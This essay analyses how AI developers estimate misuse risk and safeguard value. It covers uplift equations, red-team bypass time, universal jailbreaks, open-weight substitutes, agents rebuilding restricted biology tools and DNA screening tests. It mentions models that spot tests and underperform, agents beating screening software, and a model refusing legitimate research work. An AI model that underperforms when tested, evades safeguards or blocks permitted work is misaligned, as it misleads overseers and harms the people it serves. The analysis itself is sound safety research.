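In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show one way to turn hours into an estimate of harm. They describe a hypothetical company that hosts an AI assistant and already knows that, without safeguards, the assistant gives meaningful help with some kind of large-scale harm. Because the company can't argue that its model lacks the knowledge, it has to show that its safeguards keep the risk low enough. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Making safeguard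 evaluations actionable* contrasts this single line of argument with "a patchwork of disconnected evidence" and presents it as one of several possible approaches.

### The quantities in the model

The model concerns novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if someone works on it for more than two weeks. The calculation uses these quantities:

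- **a** is the expected number of attempts in a year.
- **D** is the expected damage from each success, in deaths, money or any other unit.
- **f(t)** describes people's patience. It gives the share of people who stop after spending time t on an attempt.
- **p(t)** is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it. It has three versions, for people with no model, with the unguarded model and with the guarded one.
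- **Q** is the number of harmful requests a person makes per week with the unguarded model.
- **E(r)** is the total extra time a person needs to get r of those requests past the safeguards.

The yearly risk, R, is the number of attempts times the damage times the average chance of success:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral takes the chance of success at each length of time, weights it by the share of people who stop at that point, and adds up the results. The uplift is then the difference between two such risks:

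uplift = R(guarded model) − R(no model)

The paper's formula for the risk with no model uses the success curve for the unguarded model. This must be a mistake, because under the paper's definitions it should use the curve for unaided people. In the earlier notation, the uplift is the average of G − N over people with different amounts of patience, multiplied by a and D.

The red team's results enter through E(r):

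p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Making r requests takes r/Q weeks with the unguarded model. The safeguards add E(r) weeks, so the person reaches the same chance of success later. If 20 requests would have taken four weeks and the safeguards add another eight, then a person has the same chance after 12 weeks with the guarded model as after four weeks with the unguarded one.

Other safeguards fit into the same equation if the developer can express them as time. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer add a time penalty to testers' recorded hours instead of actually banning their accounts, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. The penalty would be based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The equations don't include a refusal rate, so refusals matter only to the extent that they lengthen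 E(r).

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Ten people a year make an attempt, and each success causes one unit of damage. The chance of success rises in a straight line from zero to the first point in the table, and from each point to the next.

| | Stop after 4 weeks | Stop after 12 weeks | Stop after 40 weeks | Yearly risk | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
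| Chance with no model | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.013 | – |
| Chance with unguarded model | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 0.086 | 0.073 |
| Chance if safeguards triple the time for every request | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1.19% | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Chance if one week's work defeats the safeguards for good | 0.075% | 0.89% | 4.86% | 0.080 | 0.067 |

With no model, the yearly risk is 10 × 1 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01), or 0.013. The same formula gives the other rows. If safeguards make every request take three times as long, someone who stops after 12 weeks has made only as much progress as a user without safeguards makes in four. If a week's work defeats the safeguards permanently, the same person still has 11 weeks to work at full speed.

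The first safeguard removes about 95% of the uplift and the second about 9%, yet both might block every harmful request a tester makes directly. They differ because an attacker needs effort to bypass the first on every request, but only once to bypass the second. A universal jailbreak turns the first kind of safeguard into the second, so finding one matters more than a difference of a few points in the refusal rate.

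A large enough one-off obstacle can still be valuable. In this example, it would have to take about 25 weeks to defeat to lower the uplift as much as tripling does, assuming that people who wouldn't get past it in time work without the model. The only method that fully defeated Anthropic's exchange classifier took testers 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. With these invented curves, a delay that long would lower the uplift from 0.073 to about 0.057. The delay would be longer for a novice working alone and much shorter for someone using a published method.

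The delay also affects people unequally. Losing a week removes a quarter of the model's help for people who stop after four weeks, but less than 4% for those who persist for 40. The tenth who persist account for more than half of the uplift in the example, so a safeguard that mainly discourages casual users may leave most of the risk in place.

### From an estimate to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The estimate of uplift is one part of the case that Clymer and colleagues construct. Slightly simplified, their argument goes like this:

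1. The model could push this kind of risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. The tests don't understate that help. The test requests resemble the ones real attackers would make, the testers are more skilled than novices and have good reasons to succeed, and the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use.
3. The uplift model errs on the side of caution, both about the present risk and about how fast it would rise if every safeguard suddenly failed.
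4. Even after such a failure, the risk would stay below the threshold for at least a month.
5. The developer will repair the safeguards, or restrict access to the model, within a month of finding that the risk is heading for the threshold.
6. Nobody will remove or weaken the safeguards while the model is in use.

If all six are true, the risk stays below the threshold. For this to work, the developer has to keep testing after release, because far more people can then look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to follow social media and even buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might.

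The paper acknowledges that the one-month limit is arbitrary, so it uses a simulated failure to check whether the limit is short enough. In the simulation, people begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears and the guarded model starts to behave like the unguarded one. People who are partway through an attempt continue from where they were, but faster. With the example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, two months longer than the limit.

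The argument depends on that lag. If the risk had jumped to the unguarded level at once, a single month without safeguards in the worked example would contribute about 0.006 to the year's uplift, more than the other eleven months combined (less than 0.004).

The three-month figure depends on the inputs, however, and different inputs could give three weeks. The developer's month for repairs also begins only when it discovers the problem. With the simulated figures, the argument would fail if a jailbreak stayed secret for more than two months, even if the developer then repaired everything on time. Anthropic's own cases show that detection can be slow, since one researcher exchanged messages with Claude about a dangerous virus for several weeks. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, though a widely publicised one probably would.

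The second step has become harder to defend since 2025. Clymer and colleagues argued that models didn't seem able to deceive testers reliably enough to pass safety testing. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out that recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that a model that recognises this kind of trial may perform below its real ability. The developer would then underestimate how much the model helps without safeguards.

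### Where the assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift equations, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". A conservative assumption makes the estimated risk too high, so that an error doesn't endanger anyone. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it is harder than it sounds.

One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, but a model that makes success more likely could also persuade more people to try. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) allows for this by doubling the share of science graduates who would make an attempt once they know that AI improves their chances. If the guarded model in the worked example also raised the number of attempts from 10 to 20, the risk with the model would be 0.034. The risk without it would still be 0.013, so the uplift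 would be 0.021 instead of 0.004.

Choosing a high value for the number of attempts doesn't solve this, because the same number appears in both terms of the subtraction. Entering 20 attempts in both gives an uplift of only 0.008. A developer would have to enter more than 50 to reach 0.021, and few people would consider 50 a cautious estimate of 20. It would be simpler to use separate numbers for attempts with and without the model.

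The model also treats attempts as independent. Clustering of successes doesn't by itself change their expected number, but one attacker's discovery can shorten everyone else's search. The time testers needed then reflects only how long the first attacker would need, unless the red team learns of the discovery as quickly as the other attackers do.

The equation also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded model. Real people would skip a question that the model kept refusing and look for the answer in a textbook. They would use the model only where it saved them time, so the safeguards would slow them down less than the equation implies. However, the equation also assumes that getting past the safeguards doesn't make the answers worse. Claude's accuracy fell sharply under some of the methods that worked against Anthropic's older classifiers,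 so in that respect the equation overstates the risk.

The remaining assumptions are that novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt, and that they gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests a day. In their example, Clymer and colleagues set this limit at three successful requests. That made sense for a person who asks a chatbot for advice and then returns to the lab. It suits a software agent less well, because an agent can ask hundreds of questions and act on the answers without waiting for its user.

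The model is least suitable for harms that need only a few requests. If one good answer supplies most of the help, only the time needed to get that answer matters, because a ban or a repair a month later comes too late. Clymer and colleagues accept this and leave fast-moving harms as an open problem. The grant application for virus research that a user drafted with Claude in about an hour suggests that the problem isn't confined to unusual forms of misuse.

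### How much of the input is guesswork?

The red team can measure E(r), at least for its own members. Experts have to estimate most of the rest, including how many people will try, how long they will persist, how likely they are to succeed without AI and how much damage a success would do. "Expert assessment" is also the only evidence Clymer and colleagues offer for several steps of the safety case, such as the claim that the test requests are representative.

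Parry, Williams and colleagues tested how well such experts predict in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the results of the laboratory trial in Massachusetts. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish the three core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, although there were only 17 of them.

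A developer that used those forecasts would have assumed that AI more than doubled the success rate, when the trial found no benefit on that measure. This error would have made the developer more cautious. But experts who overestimate the risk from one generation of models could easily underestimate the risk from the next.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a major disease outbreak caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose, in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. When forecasters were asked to suppose that a future trial had found AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose only to 0.7%. They evidently thought a novice would need much more than laboratory skill to cause an outbreak. In a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*,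 the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several specified abilities. The matching 0.3% figures are weaker support for each other than they appear, because the surveys asked about different events and different AI abilities.

Righetti's study combines these guesses to estimate the yearly risk that a single person or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an epidemic follows. If tests showed that AI raised the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points and also helped them write satisfactory plans, the estimated yearly risk would rise from 0.15%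 to about 1%. The number of capable people would grow elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti thinks the newly capable graduates are less likely to try than trained laboratory biologists.

The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to almost 13% with it, so they overlap a great deal. Even the central estimates can differ on whether a model crosses a threshold for harm. Righetti calculates about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion, and notes that this meets the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework. The median estimates from eleven reviewers imply about 6,000 additional deaths, which at the same value per life is about $53 billion, or roughly half of OpenAI's threshold.

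Such ranges are hard to narrow for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks are so rare that there is almost no data to collect. Anterola and colleagues use the same basic formula for hacking and for biological weapons, multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm. For hacking, they can correct a bad guess using incident reports and surveys of victims. For biology, nobody can check any of the three factors against outcomes, so Anterola and colleagues conclude that they can't yet propose a numerical threshold that every company should use. Even for hacking, they guessed how much harm each form of access allows, from vetted customers to open weights. Combining red-team results with the equation for E(r) would be one way to replace those guesses.

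Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the absence of attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. That limit is high, however. Twenty years without an attack would rule out a constant yearly risk above about 14%, by the usual 95% standard, but couldn't distinguish a risk of 0.15% from one of 1%.

Murray and colleagues recommend that experts give a range for each input as well as a best guess. A computer can then draw values from those ranges thousands of times and show how widely the resulting estimates vary. This is much better than a single number because it shows whether the whole range lies below the threshold or only its middle. The method can't help if the experts' ranges are too narrow.

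Probabilities for the individual steps of a safety case are hard to combine into a probability for its conclusion. If an argument needs ten claims to be true, and the developer is 95% sure of each, then its confidence in the conclusion is only 0.95^10, or about 60%, if the claims are independent. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, it would have to be about 99.5% sure of each claim. The claims probably aren't independent, since a careless red team could undermine several at once, and nobody has a good way to measure how dependent they are.

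The uplift model is easier to trust when it compares two safeguards than when it compares one safeguard with a fixed threshold. If the safeguards don't change the number of attempts or the damage per success, errors in those two numbers scale both results equally and cancel out. In the worked example, tripling the time removes 95% of the uplift whether ten people try each year or a thousand. The comparison still depends on the success curves and on people's patience, but it avoids two of the worst guesses. Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a decision depends on its details.

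### The risk of paper safety

Safety cases have a long history in other industries, and Britain formally introduced them for nuclear power in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare that tradition with safety cases for AI and find the newer ones lacking. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights only confirm this. AI researchers, by contrast, tend to start with a finished model and then argue that it is safe to release.

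This criticism partly applies to the misuse case, in which Clymer and colleagues start with a model that already has dangerous abilities and ask whether the barriers around it are good enough. A developer that followed the older tradition would also have to explain why it left the dangerous material in the training data. But Clymer and colleagues do plan for continuous testing and a deadline for repairs after release, which is a large part of what Feakins and colleagues want.

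Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the company has already made. They link this to an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. With the uplift model, a company that wanted to release a language model could assume slightly fewer attempts or less patient attackers until the risk estimate fell below the threshold, and no record of real attacks could prove the estimate wrong. Fixing the inputs before the red team reports its results would make this harder.

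Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a short example on CBRN weapons, in which the developer adds successive layers of training and then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They don't explain how the developer would measure that risk, which is the problem Clymer and colleagues set out to solve.

### A pass mark instead of an estimate

The framework that Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026 determines whether a model has crossed a threshold rather than estimating risk, so it avoids many of these guesses and needs no figures for the number of attackers. A model crosses the threshold only if it provides material uplift, gives expert-level instruction, gives practical technical guidance in most cases, and helps people produce plans that look reliable enough to work.

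To judge reliability, Gupta and colleagues compare specialists' estimates with the record of past plots. About 55% of known chemical plots led to the use of a weapon, but only 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%) did. Specialists gave the chemical plans written with the model an average 11% chance of leading to the use of a weapon, well below the historical rate for chemical plots. They gave the radiological plans 23%, well above the historical rate for radiological plots. A 23% chance of success therefore counts as reliable for a radiological plan but would count as unreliable for a chemical one, because past chemical plots succeeded more often. The criterion also covers only plans written with the model's help, so it can't show by itself that the model made the difference.

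Another drawback of a pass mark is that it counts a near miss as no uplift. A model that improved every part of a plan by 9% of the scale would fall short of the required 10%, however many people used it. In the uplift equations, a small improvement multiplied by many attempts still adds to the total.

The most important difference is time. Participants in the trial had six hours on the first day, and those who returned had another four on the second. Amazon used the same framework when it retested its model with the new safeguards, so a pass mainly shows that the safeguards held up against people with a day or so. A safeguard that someone could defeat with a week's work could easily pass such a test, although in the worked example it lowers the estimated risk only from 0.073 to 0.067.

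Trials like this one could still replace some of the experts' guesses in the uplift model. But Gupta and colleagues measured how specialists rated written plans, while the model's curves require the chance that an attempt succeeds, so someone still has to estimate how much a better plan raises that chance.

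## Does one developer's safeguard matter when other models are available?

The estimates of uplift so far don't account for people trying another model after one refuses them, which some already do. When Claude blocked biology requests from the reseller's platform that Anthropic investigated in 2026, the platform sent those questions to other companies' more permissive models.

A safeguard on one model reduces risk less when attackers can switch to a more helpful one. In the earlier notation, U is an attacker's chance of success with an unguarded model and G is the chance with the guarded one. Let S be the chance with the most helpful substitute the attacker can get. An attacker willing to switch has a chance of G or S, whichever is higher. Suppose U is 10%, G is 3% and S is 9%. The safeguard then lowers the chance of success by seven percentage points for an attacker who stays with the guarded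 model, but by only one for an attacker who switches. If half of attackers switch, the average reduction is four points. If half switch but S is only 4%, the average reduction is six and a half points.

### The case that a refusal is symbolic

Even if a developer's refusals never fail and its classifiers miss nothing, an attacker may be able to download a model of similar ability and remove its refusals. In that case, the developer's safeguard is symbolic under the working definitions, because it leaves the attacker's chance of success about the same.

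A redundant safeguard still burdens legitimate users when it blocks harmless requests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam, an open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection AI, complied with 81.5% of harmless requests in the company's own tests, so it refused or deflected nearly one in five. It did much better on a separate set of harmless biology questions, answering 97.2%. An attacker can remove Beam's refusals, while an ordinary user who doesn't know how has to put up with them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise says that efforts to control which AI systems people build and who gets them impede good uses as well as bad ones.

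However, the sceptical argument holds only under certain conditions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three for misuse: attackers must know that the permissive model exists and can help them, they must be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using two models together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

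The first two probably fail most often for novices, who may know only the famous chatbots and have no machine that can run a large open model. The reseller's platform illustrates the third, since it also got editorial help from Claude on the same research. Claude's refusals didn't stop the project, but removing them might still have mattered. The sceptical view is therefore much more convincing for a patient, technically skilled group than for the beginners many of these safeguards are meant to stop.

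### How far behind are open models?

Even if every ability eventually reaches open-weight models, guarding the strongest models delays wide access to it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It is the time between the first demonstration of an ability and its wide availability (*Helen Toner*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast interview). Toner thinks making the most of this time is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread of AI. Bernardi and colleagues likewise expect limits on the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

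A buffer's value depends partly on its length. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used outside data to estimate the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the most recent estimate here, from July 2026, but covers only hacking. Zhang cites the longest estimate, which comes from the research group Epoch AI.

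| Published | What the estimate compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (Epoch AI) | Overall capability | 6 to 12 months |
| December 2025 | General tests of maths, coding, languages and reasoning | 4 months |
| December 2025 | Length of the software, hacking and reasoning tasks a model can finish | Up to 8 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber only: open models released from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
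| July 2026 | Cyber only: short tasks, two open models from 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber only: long simulated attacks, best open model | Just under 7 months |

These figures measure past gaps and don't show when open models will catch up. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was still significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models.

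Open models can lag by fewer months and still be just as far behind in ability. If an ability doubles every ten months, a model ten months behind has half the ability of the leader. If it doubles every five months, a model five months behind also has half. Defenders then have half as long to prepare for the same increase in ability.

None of the figures in the table measures the lag in biology or chemistry, and AISI says its hacking results should not be used to infer other capabilities. The evidence on biology covers only individual points in time. Zhang notes that in August 2025, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model from OpenAI on one test of practical laboratory knowledge. This result doesn't show when open models caught up or whether they have kept up since.

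A proper estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology would require giving both the same tests over several years. It would also require versions of the closed models without safeguards, which outsiders mostly don't have, so the lag is harder to measure in biology than in mathematics.

A delay of the same length also probably helps less in biology than in software security. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, while a government needs years to improve disease surveillance or speed up vaccine production. In four to eight months, it could start that work but not finish it. The delay has some value even if nobody prepares. If an open release would add one percentage point to the yearly risk of an attack, holding it back for six months would give a one-time reduction of about half a point.

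AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes making this gap a policy. But the article concedes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, that a frontier model may bring unfamiliar risks, and that an open model may be impossible to withdraw once those risks appear. These points are a fairly good argument for the policy, because if a new ability appears first in a hosted model, people can find out what it does while the developer can still restrict it.

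### Immaterial compared with what?

A developer can also use the availability of other models as a reason to release its own. Reflection AI rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model makes no material difference compared with similar open-weight models. In its November 2026 report, the company compares its model Beam with 12 open-weight models and calls Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

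That comparison looks fair on the published scores. Beam came eighth of the 13 models on two tests of general biology. It came first on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, with 61%, but only one point separated the top five. That test is less reassuring when the models are compared with human experts, because all 13 scored at least 48% and the experts' reference score was 31%. Beam can therefore contain a great deal of knowledge about pathogens even if it adds very little to what open models already offer.

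Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points, and 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros are consistent with that conclusion, at least for a five-hour task. But no group worked without a model, so the trial couldn't measure uplift, and it was far too small to detect a modest difference between the two models.

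Modest differences from one release to the next can add up to a larger change in a novice's chance of success, just as they did for test scores in the earlier example of five releases. In an invented sequence of releases, every developer regards its model as immaterial if it adds less than one percentage point to that chance.

| | Chance of success | Rise over the best existing model | Rise over no model |
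|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2.0% | – | – |
| First release | 2.9% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Second release | 3.7% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Third release | 4.6% | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Fourth release | 5.5% | 0.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Fifth release | 6.3% | 0.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Sixth release | 7.2% | 0.9 points | 5.2 points |

All six releases pass and all six findings are correct, but the chance of success has more than tripled. A rule that capped the chance of success at two points above its level without a model would have stopped the third release.

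The developers probably couldn't detect the individual steps. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.9%, a trial would need about 4,600 people in each group, compared with about 250 for the whole rise from 2.0% to 7.2%. A developer that compares its model with the previous one will therefore usually find no significant difference, even when there is a real one. Comparing the model with no model is more cautious and much easier.

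With a fixed baseline, a seventh model with a 7.2% success rate would fail the two-point rule, even though publishing it might change nothing. A developer needs the comparison with existing models to estimate what its own release would change, and the comparison with no model to see how bad the situation has become. But no single developer controls the combined effect of all the models.

Other developers also consider their rivals' models, as Reflection does. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models in some way. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks at that time allowed them to relax their own safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without equivalent ones. OpenAI could do so only if it admitted the change publicly, the change didn't meaningfully increase the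 overall risk, and its safeguards stayed more protective than the rival's. It is a little odd that OpenAI would adjust its safeguards to rivals' releases when it measures help to novices against a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021.

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't add meaningfully to the total risk. All three are difficult because companies struggle to judge even their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards confidential. A mistake at any step can lead to weaker safeguards, and competition gives a company a reason to make one. The brief notes that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. It also warns of a "race to the bottom", in which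 one careless developer sets the standard for everyone.

The airline comparison is slightly unfair, because an airline's precautions protect its own passengers whatever its rivals do, whereas an attacker refused by one model can ask another. But it does show why it matters which rival the attacker chooses. The models with the weakest safeguards may also get the least official attention. The US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

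### Rebuilding a restricted tool

An attacker may not need a published substitute if an AI agent can build one. This matters most for specialised biology models, which predict or design molecules. As *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out, these models can't recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on outside controls. One such control is managed access, in which a developer decides who may use a tool. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends stricter limits on access to riskier tools, balanced against the need to give scientists equitable access.

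*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could get round such controls by rebuilding a tool from its published description. The researchers, from AISI and SecureBio, chose three tools of increasing complexity. They gave each agent either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, along with training data and 12 hours on one graphics chip, but no internet access. They scored each rebuilt tool on one main function, as a percentage of the original's score.

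All four agents matched the simplest tool, which its developers had never released, with average scores between 99% and 102%. On the intermediate tool, each agent's best attempt with the full paper scored between 82% and 112%. Agents scored above 100% by working harder to improve that one measure, not by building a better tool overall. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One got scores close to 100% by looking up known structures, when the task was to generate new ones. An attempt cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

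Two of the four agents ran on open-weight models, so a company that hosts its model couldn't have prevented these results by refusing. The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the work. The refusal inconvenienced legitimate researchers but didn't stop them, and Claude Opus 5, from the same company, produced the best version of the intermediate tool.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding a tool's code does not by itself ensure control over what the tool can do. Publishing less detail didn't help much either. For the intermediate tool, the average score was 84.5% with the abstract alone and 92.2% with the full paper.

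The results are weaker evidence about the tools that most need protection. The only unreleased tool was also the simplest, so the study can't show whether secrecy would protect a complex one. The agents' failure on the most complex tool doesn't show that they can't build it, because the original developers' training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same 12-hour limit. Recalling details from their training may also have helped the agents. An automated check found clear or possible signs of such recall in 24 of 72 attempts, most of them on the intermediate tool, which is the oldest of the three.

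The agents also had the training data, which someone trying to copy a restricted tool might not have. If the data is already public, keeping the code secret may add only a few hours and a few dollars to the job, but managed access could still be a real obstacle if the developer can keep the data private. The researchers therefore recommend more work on controlling data, which fits the earlier finding that data was the main cost of undoing a filter.

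### Barriers that apply whichever model someone uses

Many specialists put more weight on obstacles outside the models. An attacker still has to obtain materials, equipment and sometimes custom-made DNA, whichever model gave the advice. Suppose controls on those supplies stop three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. In the example at the start, the chance of success with an unguarded model falls from 10% to 2.5%, and the chance without a model falls from 2% to 0.5%. The uplift shrinks from eight percentage points to two, and an attacker can't restore it by switching models. Unlike refusals, the controls also protect against people who never use AI.

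Nuclear weapons are the best example of such a barrier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that efforts to stop their spread have been at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Enforcement still took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Model weights have no equivalent bottleneck, since anyone can copy them. The comparison therefore supports controlling materials much more than controlling models in the same way.

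The physical barriers to other weapons vary a great deal. In the record of past plots that Gupta and colleagues used, chemical plots led to the use of a weapon far more often than radiological ones, so we can't assume that the difficulty of getting materials will stop a chemical attack as reliably as a nuclear one.

In biology, one barrier is DNA order screening, in which a company that makes DNA can compare each request with a database of dangerous sequences before filling it. AI could weaken this barrier too. Reflection's report includes a test of whether agents running on open-weight models could get restricted sequences past screening software. The best of the 13 models earned 46% of the available marks on average, and Beam earned 28%. The test had only ten sequences, other AI models marked the answers, and nobody ordered any DNA, so the scores don't show how often the agents would fool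 a real supplier. Even so, the results show that developers of screening software need to test it against current models.

The invented figures above therefore need correcting, because they assume that the controls work equally well against people with and without AI. If a model also helped its users get past some of the controls, so that the controls stopped only half of their attempts, their chance of success would be 5% and the uplift 4.5 points. The controls would still achieve a larger reduction than a perfect refusal does against someone who can switch to a model with an S of 9%.

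Public health measures such as early detection, treatment and vaccines work later, by lowering the expected damage from each successful attack, which is D in the uplift equations. They also help against natural outbreaks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists using AI to monitor pathogens and testing new biosecurity technologies faster among its priorities. Both would let defenders benefit from the technical progress they are worried about.

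A developer's own safeguard still has some value because the outside barriers are incomplete and AI companies don't control most of them. A company that guards the strongest model can deter people who won't switch to another and delay those who will. Whether the delay has a lasting effect depends largely on whether governments and DNA suppliers use those months to strengthen barriers that don't depend on any one model.

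## Who outside the company can check the promise?

A government that wants to use such a delay needs to know whether the safeguards behind it work, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that built them. That evidence is useful. For example, Anthropic published the rounds in which testers fully defeated its classifiers. But a company decides which tests to run, when to stop and what to release, and a bad result can hold up a very expensive product.

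### What an outside tester needs

An outside tester needs an unguarded version of the model to compare with one that has every safeguard a real user would face, including the account checks and the staff who investigate alerts. A tester who attacks only the classifiers does not learn whether the company would notice a month of suspicious questions.

Short tests can miss serious failures too. The one serious failure in Anthropic's final classifier system took 30 hours to find, so a review lasting two working days would probably have missed it.

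Testers must also be free to publish their results. Suppose a poor safeguard has a 30% chance of passing any one outside review. A company that commissions five independent reviews and chooses which to release has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of having at least one pass to show the public. For secret subjects such as warhead design, testers also need security clearance.

### Who has had which

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) probably has the best all-round access of any public body. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI's testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body and says it helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. But companies grant this access voluntarily. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and in May 2026 it added an agreement with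 Microsoft that covers safeguard testing. A company that disliked the results could end the arrangement, although people would notice.

AISI's publications are also less specific than a customer might want. The government's press release highlights a 40-fold rise in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak but doesn't name either system, so readers can't tell whose safeguards improved. The 2026 AISI blog posts that do name the model under test are usually about hacking or the behaviour of AI agents, not weapons.

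Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Under an earlier name, it joined AISI in testing a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. It has since published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's permission. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the department's leaders hesitated. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared within days. A tester's own government can therefore suppress a result as effectively as a company can. The former official favours restrictions on Chinese models, so has a reason to want more of these reports, but the account of the delay is first-hand.

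The NNSA had the clearance and more than a year to test Claude, but it has not published what it found. It also helped build the classifier whose labels it then checked, so it wasn't a fully independent judge of that tool.

A newer arrangement may combine deep access with publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which has the most obvious expertise in biological weapons, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether this approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason to doubt this is that Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can presumably stop inviting them back, so even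 an evaluator without shares risks losing future evaluations if its report is harsh.

Some companies pay bounty hunters to find jailbreaks. The hunters test the real classifiers and can spend weeks on them, but they don't get the unguarded model, and the company sets the questions and the rewards. Anthropic's bounty program has hundreds of participants, and the company aims to build an internal red team that finds more jailbreaks than all of them combined. Such a team would probably improve Anthropic's safeguards, but the public would have to rely more on what Anthropic says about them.

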